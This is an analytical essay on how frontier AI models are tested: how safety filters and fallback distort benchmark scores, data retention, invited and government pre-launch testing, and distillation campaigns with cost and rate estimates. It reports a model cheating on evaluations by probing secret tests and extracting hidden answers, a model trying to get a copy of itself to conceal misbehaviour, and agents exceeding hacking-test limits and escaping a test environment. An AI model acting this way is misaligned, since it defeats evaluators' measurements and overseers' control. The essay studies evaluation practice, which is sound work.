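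At first, Anthropic also had a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as expecting this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but anyone testing how well Fable 5 could do AI research was likely to be affected. Those testers could have mistaken the weakened answers for the model's real ability, whereas a refusal would have shown them that something was missing from their results. After complaints, Anthropic announced that it would make these interventions visible too and send the requests to Opus 4.8.

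Several organisations could test Fable 5 only in part. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, reports a high rate of refusals, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity, so the company had Opus 4.8 take over the refused tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, had early access and recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks across its main index. About 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, triggered the filters. According to BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, Fable 5 refused every task in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program by studying the program's behaviour. It still ranked first, presumably because another model completed the tasks.

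Compagna, by contrast, saw no refusals, although all 200 tasks came from real security flaws. The model was told to write secure code but not that the missing code was critical to security, which may be why the tasks didn't trigger the classifiers. Or some fallbacks may have gone unnoticed, since Claude Code recorded them in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Compagna inspected the conversations from the first test and found no blocks, but he wrote that he hadn't checked the second test, in Cursor, well enough to rule out fallback with certainty.

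Anthropic reported that classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This is compatible with the higher rates testers saw, because benchmarks contain more questions about viruses and hacking than ordinary users ask. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback in 2% of tasks on a test of office work.

A score "with fallback" is a score for a pair of models. For the later Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to take one apart. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The published scores imply that 16 of those 23 ended in success, which gives three possible results:

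| Treatment of the 23 flagged tasks | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback models' results | 85.0% | Service for a customer who uses fallback |
| Count all 23 as failures | 79.0% | Service for a customer who doesn't |
| Leave them out | 86.5% | Fable 5.1 on tasks that got past the filters |

The first figure suits a company deciding whether to buy the service, and the last comes closest to measuring the model's own ability. But comparing the last figure with other models' scores is fair only if those models are scored on the same 244 tasks, because the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

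Counting refusals as failures instead of allowing fallback barely changes scores on some tests but greatly lowers them on others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% with fallback and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures how much science the underlying model knows.

Without a breakdown, readers can only work out a range for Fable 5's own performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 53%, with fallback in 9% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 got every rerouted question right, Fable 5 supplied 44 of the 53 points, a success rate of 48% on the questions it answered. If Opus 4.8 got them all wrong, Fable 5's rate was 58%. The underlying model might have solved all of the blocked questions or none, so without filters it could have scored anywhere from 44% to 62%.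 The reported score was a little more than 7 points above the next-best model's. Artificial Analysis can narrow the range from its own records, but only Anthropic and users of the unfiltered version can find out how the model does on the blocked questions.

The filters also made testing more expensive, because Anthropic still charged for rerouted requests, as The Decoder noted. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 on Humanity's Last Exam alone, more than it had for any previous model.

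Anthropic added the filters because it believed the model could give real help to people planning cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. In biology, it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow list of weapons-related questions was enough. It said it had made the filters overcautious to release the model sooner and would reduce false alarms later. It also regarded an answer from Opus 4.8 as far better than a refusal, which is true for most customers, though a refusal is better for a tester who doesn't notice the switch.

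Progress on reducing false alarms has been uneven. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1 still refused many harmless biology requests, often partway through a task. In those cases the model had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before it was blocked. If a fallback model finishes such a task, the result is the work of both models.

### Private questions and 30-day retention

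Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 requests and replies for 30 days. Many business customers had agreements under which the company stored nothing, but these no longer applied to models of this class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, each unremarkable by itself, in the hope that one gets through. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. The company said it would use the data only for safety work, not for training, and that its staff could read conversations only through a controlled process that logs every access.

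This was a serious problem for testers with secret questions. If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers, as Fable 5 apparently did with those 33 published security fixes. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, therefore requires every developer whose models it tests to keep no data. In June it declined to run its private tests on Fable 5, but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. In early September, Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published score on ARC-AGI-3. METR also requires companies that host open models for its private tasks to keep no data.

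Anthropic's promise not to train on the data addresses part of the concern, but ARC Prize would still have had to trust the company's storage and explain to other developers why they should accept stricter terms. Anthropic deletes most data after 30 days, but it can keep flagged material for longer, and its reviewers may read it. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore had the least privacy, because questions about hacking and biology are the most likely to be flagged.

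The data retention requirement also took up testers' time. Organisations with zero-retention agreements had to change the setting for each workspace, and those using Microsoft's cloud had to set up a separate subscription. An engineer can do either in an hour, but a legal department may take a week to approve it, and Fable 5 was available for only three days.

Anthropic now lets some organisations use Fable models without retention. It launched Claude Opus 5 in July with no retention requirement, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. ARC Prize had verified scores for that model on launch day. Anthropic could have made a similar exception for a few known benchmark organisations in June. It would have been somewhat less able to detect attacks from those accounts, but a foundation running a fixed set of puzzles is an unlikely source of attacks.

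### What testers lose when access ends

Compagna's second test finished on 12 June, just before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, and the results came out on 17 June. A short rerun might have settled some open questions. Cursor had served a mixture of two versions of the model during the test, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, and Compagna had run each task only once. He thought fallback to Opus 4.8 was an unlikely explanation for such strong results. That seems right, but by the time the results came out, neither he nor any reader could check.

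Developers' own figures also become harder to check. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its technical report on the two models. The report had described a change to the grading of one benchmark that Anthropic had not yet made in the runs behind its published scores. The mistake may have been harmless, but no outside user could run the benchmark on Fable 5 that day to see how much the grading change affected the score.

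The tests themselves can also contain errors. On the day of the suspension, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* records that scores rose across the board, though the rankings stayed broadly similar. A tester can regrade saved replies if only the official answer was wrong, but needs access to the model again if the question has changed. Epoch published scores for Fable 5 on the corrected version, but could not have done so for a model it had not run in time.

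Benchmarks also get too easy and need replacing. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and updated the estimates for many earlier models, which put old and new models on the same scale. Testers could not have run the new tasks on a model that was public for a week in 2025, and they would have no reliable way to convert its old score.

A model that returns under the same name may have changed. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested Fable 5 in June and again in July, after its return. Its score on software tasks fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in diagnosing faults from a system's records, where the score dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for building connections between programs fell by only 2 points. Mercor attributed the decline to the classifier that Anthropic had added during the outage.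 That explanation fits the results for legal and business work, which barely changed. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that the model solved 246 of 480 of these tasks in June, and it solved 243 in July.

Mercor could see the change only because it had run the same tests during the three days in June. Someone who first tested Fable 5 in July would get a fair picture of the new service but could not reproduce the June scores. Saving every request, reply, setting and log entry partly solves this problem. Others can later regrade the answers, look for cheating or search for a behaviour that nobody had thought of at the time, although they can't ask the model new questions.

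### Many testers or a chosen few

The best argument for a short public window is that it brings in people no developer would have invited. The day after launch, 3h4x tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on ten tasks each, running every task three times, because both models had got perfect marks on an earlier set. Compagna tested whether the model writes secure code, while Anthropic's launch material concentrated on how well it breaks into systems. Neither tester needed approval for the test or its results.

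Having many testers also helps. 3h4x's test involved 30 requests to Fable 5. A hundred people doing the same would send 3,000, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand fault at least once. On average, three of the hundred would see it, once each. Each would probably take it for a glitch, and nobody would connect the three cases unless they were all reported in the same place. A single tester who sent all 3,000 requests would have all the cases in one file. The public is good at finding obvious faults, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but poor at measuring how often anything happens, because nobody counts the uses in which nothing unusual happens.

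Many of the early tests also overlap. If a dozen organisations run well-known benchmarks in the first three days, they will mostly confirm one another's scores, which is useful but teaches less than a dozen different tests would. Few of them will spend those days on a slow, original test that might produce no results before the model is withdrawn.

Adding more public testers reveals little about a model's dangerous abilities, because people who test a filtered model on hacking or biology mainly learn about its filters and the weaker model behind them. A small group testing without the filters can learn more about those abilities in a week than the whole public can, provided it is free to publish what it finds.

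## Testing by invited outsiders before a public launch

Developers already invite small groups to test some frontier models before launch, sometimes with the filters off. If these testers find a problem, the developer can still delay the launch or add a safeguard. Amazon's researchers found their bypass of Fable 5 after the model's public launch. But the developer decides who takes part, which version they test and for how long, and often has a say in what they publish.

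### Who takes part, and what they get

Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. Together they spoke 45 languages, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. For narrower technical questions, OpenAI turns to specialists. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, it named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or hack. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended and says the outside teams apply their own methods.

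Testers often get a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave them early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the model may change before launch, so their results may not apply to the public version. Waiting for the final candidate avoids this problem but leaves less time for testing.

Invited testers can also get a model without its safeguards. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol runs with classifiers that can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is producing it, according to the system card, OpenAI's technical report accompanying the launch. METR received what it calls a "railfree" version, apparently one without such restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

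### How long invited testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, lists the periods of access that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with spot checks and corrections by a person, and miclchen advises readers to check the original documents. The figures below come from this compilation, which includes a quotation from a system card or a METR report for most of them. It estimates that GPT-4o's red teamers had access for two and a half months before launch. OpenAI's entry in the OECD pilot gives this some independent support, saying that they had access for "several months".

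| Model and launch date | Tester | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, 3 weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, for two checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
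| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |

Many invited testing periods are no longer than a short public window. The UK institute had Opus 4.6 for about as long as the public had Fable 5 before the June shutdown. So the main advantage of an invitation is often the version of the model testers receive and the chance to influence the launch.

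Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Three business days is 15% of that. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, but it is unclear whether that access lasted until launch day. The compilation can't show what is typical, because developers don't disclose most testing periods. Companies have little reason to advertise very short ones, so the real average could be lower than the disclosed periods suggest.

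Testers also have less time to test than the access period suggests. METR received o1-preview nine days before its launch and stopped testing after six, because the developer needs time to read the results and prepare its own report. METR delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. The access period includes weekends, as when the UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic launched it the following Monday. Automated tests can run over a weekend, but someone has to notice when they break. A tester who gets a model seven days before launch, loses the weekend and spends two days writing up has three days left for testing.

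The developer may also replace the model partway through testing. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. That was probably better than a rushed assessment, which readers might have taken as evidence that the model was safe. But Anthropic launched the model on 5 February anyway, so a formal assessment from Apollo was not a condition of release.

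### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an invited tester can get extensive access and information but still have little certainty about its findings. METR (2026) received the two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It published its findings on 26 June, when OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners.

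METR tested the model on its usual software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

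METR then had to decide how to score those runs, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

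The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which denies a model credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting cheating as success gives it credit for tasks that may be beyond it. Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

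More days with the model would not have been enough to settle this. METR thinks its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so it might get a clearer result by rewriting the instructions, fixing the loopholes and running everything again. That would take a longer evaluation, and the model might find other loopholes.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers, which outside testing is supposed to check.

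METR also found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. If OpenAI and METR could catch the cheating, they would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This argument gets weaker as models get better at hiding things, and OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model cheats less, testers will need to know whether training made it more honest or only more careful. METR thinks an ordinary pre-launch test cannot establish this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

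METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that it did not change any conclusions as a result. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The finding about cheating was published even though it was unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that the review was light this time.

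### Government testers and the June 2026 order

A government institute can get a model early without depending on the developer for money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, attributes that figure to the centre's director, Chris Fall.

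Very little of that work is public. CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which cover weaknesses in their security. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was reining in the centre, and Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked them to let it publish as much as possible, since other researchers build on its results.

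The UK AI Security Institute does similar work under similar time pressure. For example, it briefly tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of its hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides choose "trusted partners" to get the model early too. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

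Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch, so the public may wait much longer than a month. Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, roughly what the EU code recommends. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order does not require anyone to publish what the government finds.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not release it. On 4 August, it presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

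Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed at the meeting. The framework covers only models whose weights the developer keeps private. During the government's review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with few employees allowed to use it and detailed records of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release. That avoids the checkpoint problem but leaves less time to change a model if the review goes badly.

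Keeping the hacking test secret is easy to defend, since publishing it would show developers what to train for and attackers what to try. Secrecy about the rules on access is harder to justify. The order classifies the test and its threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing, with no law behind the process, which products companies may release. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

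"Voluntary" also needs some qualification. A company that refuses to take part breaks no rule, but it has seen the government intervene in other ways. The government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after previewing what the model could do, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

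The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, make independent assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't rely on developers for funding. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

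### Letting testers in during training

A test just before launch comes too late for some risks. In its report on GPT-5, METR pointed out that a model can be dangerous before its public release, for instance if it sabotages further AI development inside the company. METR wrote that developers would ideally assess such risks before or during training.

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups test its models during training. It was in talks with METR and with Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. Ten days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, the announcement was less specific than Altman's promise. OpenAI named no partner, gave no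 date and set no terms of access. It said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, as some had done before. The announcement left unclear how long evaluators would stay, which versions they could test and whether OpenAI could block their reports.

A week earlier, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and agreed to pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a very large customer for Anthropic's coding program. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a common fund or from governments, but neither source of funding exists yet.

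METR has also begun to look beyond single launches. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. None of this depends on a launch date, and an evaluator who returns every few months can see whether the risks are growing or shrinking.

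### Should outsiders have lasting access?

Some researchers want outsiders to have access to the strongest internal models all the time, not just for a test. The essay *Model access for third-parties*, written around the end of June 2026, uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models available to a developer's employees and those available to outside safety researchers. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It focuses mainly on using the models for safety research, since AI systems could do a great deal of that work.

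The essay argues that the same delay will matter more as progress speeds up. If a model's usefulness grows at a constant exponential rate, outsiders with a three-month-old model are always behind by the same factor. If growth is faster than exponential, the factor rises. In one forecast the essay uses, the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold in February 2029, while a model three months older speeds it up 9-fold. By May the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the insiders' advantage has grown from about 9 times to about 20. These numbers are very speculative, and the essay says they overstate the gap because AI will help less in many of the fields where outsiders work. The conclusion that the gap will widen depends only on growth being faster than exponential, not on these figures.

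In the comments, one reader says that most people working on safety will be outside the leading company when the work matters most, if only because most companies won't be the leader. Another says that safeguards against hacking had become a huge obstacle to research on controlling AI. A METR employee writes that testing Fable 5 only with its safeguards in place would seriously hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. Another reply says that Apollo had no access to Fable without the strict filters on AI research.

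The most serious objection is security. More users mean more accounts for spies to steal, and tests with lowered safeguards can do damage. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that some of its models broke into three companies' systems during such tests, and OpenAI had said that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

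Supporters reply that outsiders can work through an API while the developer keeps the weights, and that developers will need to protect their models against their own employees anyway. One commenter on the essay thinks the total risk would rise little if there were about a fifth as many outside users as employees with access. This is a good answer to worries about theft but not about escape, because a model reached through an API can still attack other computers if the tester's setup is weak. Requiring secure test environments makes sense, though in practice this requirement favours a few well-equipped groups or tests on the developer's premises.

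Testers who work in the company's building under a nondisclosure agreement, and want to be invited back, have reasons to soften their criticism, which makes their independence harder to protect. Commenters disagree about whether METR should keep quiet about special access. One finds it reasonable, because other groups might otherwise pester the companies for the same access and make them less generous. Another can't see why safety organisations should make the companies' arguments for them. I think the second commenter is right on this point, because readers can't judge a test without knowing which safeguards were on. A written right to publish, with a narrow exception for trade secrets and dangerous details, would help more than good relations with the company.

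Developers could also leave out the testers most likely to embarrass them. The essay's list of possible outsiders includes METR, academic laboratories and engineers building safety tools, though it accepts that three to five organisations might provide most of the benefit. The US framework has a similar problem because the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' paper proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what the partners do. A rejected applicant could then see which requirement it had failed to meet. A minimum testing period would still be necessary, because a developer could otherwise admit its harshest critic but allow only three working days for testing.

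## How much of a model can be copied in a few days

To copy a model's abilities, a company needs the same access as any paying customer, a large set of questions and somewhere to store the replies. At the highest pace reported in 2026, it could collect about 21 million exchanges in a week. It is much less clear how good a model those exchanges would produce, and model developers disagree about it.

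### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights because someone who distills has only the model's text and still has to train another model on it. Customers can't download the weights during a public window, so a rival can only distill the model unless it gets the weights through a spy or a break-in.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. Training does this by reducing a number called the loss:

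L = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln qₜ(v)

Here t counts the positions in the answer and v runs through the vocabulary. The teacher gives token v the probability pₜ(v), and the student gives it qₜ(v). The loss is lowest when the two agree everywhere. A copier who has only the teacher's text uses a simpler version:

L = −Σₜ ln qₜ(yₜ)

Here, yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t. The student improves by assigning that token a higher probability, and how it divides the remaining probability among the other tokens makes no difference.

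Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, imagines a teacher model that looks at a picture and sees an 85% chance of a motorcycle, 12% of an e-bike, 2.7% of a donkey and 0.3% of a Sesame Street character. Suppose one student model gives the same figures and another swaps those for the e-bike and the donkey. If the copier sees only the word "motorcycle", both students have a loss of 0.16 and look equally good. With the full probabilities, the first has a loss of 0.51 and the second 0.65, so one example reveals the mistake.

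A copier could estimate the hidden probabilities by asking the same question hundreds of times and counting the replies. This works for one-word answers, but long answers to the same question soon diverge, after which the copier has only one sample at each position. Commercial APIs don't provide the probabilities the original method needs, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so nearly all copying of closed models uses text alone.

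A teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to the same problem, the teacher scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four answers score 9, 6, 5 and 4, the average is 6, so training reinforces the first and discourages the last two. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Software can check many maths and coding answers, so a grading model is most useful for work that can't be checked automatically.

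Grading is a poor fit for a short window. The grader has to read the student's own answers, which change as the student improves, so the copier needs the grader for as long as training lasts. At Fable 5's price, reading a 20,000-token answer costs 20 cents, so reading ten million of them would cost $2 million. A copier with only a few days of access could collect a set of graded answers and train a cheaper grader on them, but that grader would probably be less accurate.

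The most valuable text to copy is often a model's chain of thought, including its false starts and corrections, which many developers hide or show only in summary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers this reasoning a prime target for copiers in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Without it, the student model gets the solution to a hard problem but no example of how to reach it. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that such data would be very hard to train on. Anthropic says some copiers have obtained hidden reasoning anyway.

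### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on copying. In February, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell access to in China (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it reported several more campaigns, some far larger (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Much of the copying targeted agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor.

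| Company | Period | Exchanges | Main targets | Seven days at that average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, images | Unknown |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and use of tools | Unknown |
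| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, judging answers | 140,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 11.5 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | Reasoning | 1.75 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cleaning and judging training data | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning | 6 million |

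Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 35 a second. At that rate, it would have matched MiniMax's total in less than five days.

These are Anthropic's own counts, which outsiders can't check, and they have changed over time. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, a June letter to US senators put Alibaba's total at nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September figure covers a partly overlapping period and is more than five times as high. Alibaba's traffic may have risen sharply in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

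MiniMax's campaign is the most relevant to short windows. Anthropic released a new model while the campaign was running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. A copier with a working system therefore loses about a day at most. If it sent 3 million requests a day and moved half of them to a new model after 24 hours, it would collect 9 million exchanges in a seven-day window and 3 million in a three-day one.

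For Fable 5, the accounts conflict. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in a joint advisory on distillation that Moonshot had extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, in which Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the filters. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could have collected the data and gained little from them, but it is odd that Anthropic doesn't describe such a campaign, since it was best placed to notice one.

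Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it never opened to the public.

### Thirteen million exchanges in a week

A copier would have to make about 21 requests a second, day and night, to match MiniMax's total of 13 million exchanges in seven days. Doing it in three days would take about 50 a second. Alibaba's measured peak was above the seven-day rate, so one company has already worked that fast, but the three-day rate is about 45% higher than that peak.

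The cost depends on the length of the requests and replies. At Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, an exchange with 2,000 tokens in and 4,000 out costs 2 cents plus 20 cents. Thirteen million of them cost about $2.9 million. Other assumptions give very different bills:

| Exchanges | Tokens in / out | Cost | Requests a second, 7 days | Requests a second, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
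| 150,000 | 2,000 / 4,000 | $33,000 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 2,000 / 4,000 | $220,000 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 13 million | 2,000 / 4,000 | $2.9 million | 21 | 50 |
| 13 million, with long reasoning | 2,000 / 20,000 | $13.3 million | 21 | 50 |
| 13 million steps of agentic tasks | 50,000 / 4,000 | $9.1 million | 21 | 50 |
| 151 million | 2,000 / 4,000 | $33 million | 250 | 583 |

The agentic steps need long inputs because a model usually rereads its task history at every step. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the cost of these inputs.

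A company that trains frontier models can afford most of this. For comparison, DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training its V3 model, a figure that the US agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Money becomes the main limit only if the copier wants very large numbers of complete agentic tasks. Mercor measured an average of 1.3 million tokens per office task. At that rate, a million complete runs would cost at least $13 million, and 13 million would cost $169 million.

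Training the student on the replies adds little time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A student that uses 32 billion parameters per token, trained on the 52 billion tokens of output in the main example, would need about 10²² operations, or roughly seven hours on a thousand high-end chips. Reinforcement learning afterwards can take far more computation.

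Rate limits would stop a single ordinary customer from completing 13 million exchanges in a week. With a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, one account could complete about 336,000 exchanges in seven days or 144,000 in three, so reaching 13 million in a week would take 39 such accounts. A large legitimate customer could ask for a higher limit, but a company in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell could not. The reported campaigns used thousands of accounts, far more than 39, so rate limits were probably not what held them back.

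Good prompts are harder to get. Lambert says that the sets used for this kind of training contain around a million prompts, and that obtaining them is now often the hardest part. Prompts for agentic tasks are the hardest to obtain because each task needs a working environment, such as a software project with a fault to fix and tests that show whether the fix works. If each task takes 50 steps, 13 million exchanges cover only 260,000 tasks, but the copier still has to build or find all of them before the window opens.

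Companies with popular products can also get prompts from their own users. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies. Moonshot also passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers to customers as its own model's. At that pace, customers would supply about 210,000 new prompts in a week.

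For a copier with its prompts ready, detection is the main limit, and the developer has little time to act. At 21 requests a second, the copier collects a million exchanges in 13 hours, and at 50 a second it needs only five and a half. If the developer takes two days to notice and stop the seven-day campaign, the copier has 3.7 million exchanges, which it keeps even after its accounts are banned. So a newcomer is likely to run out of good prompts first, while an established company is more likely to be caught before it reaches any other limit.

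### What the student gains

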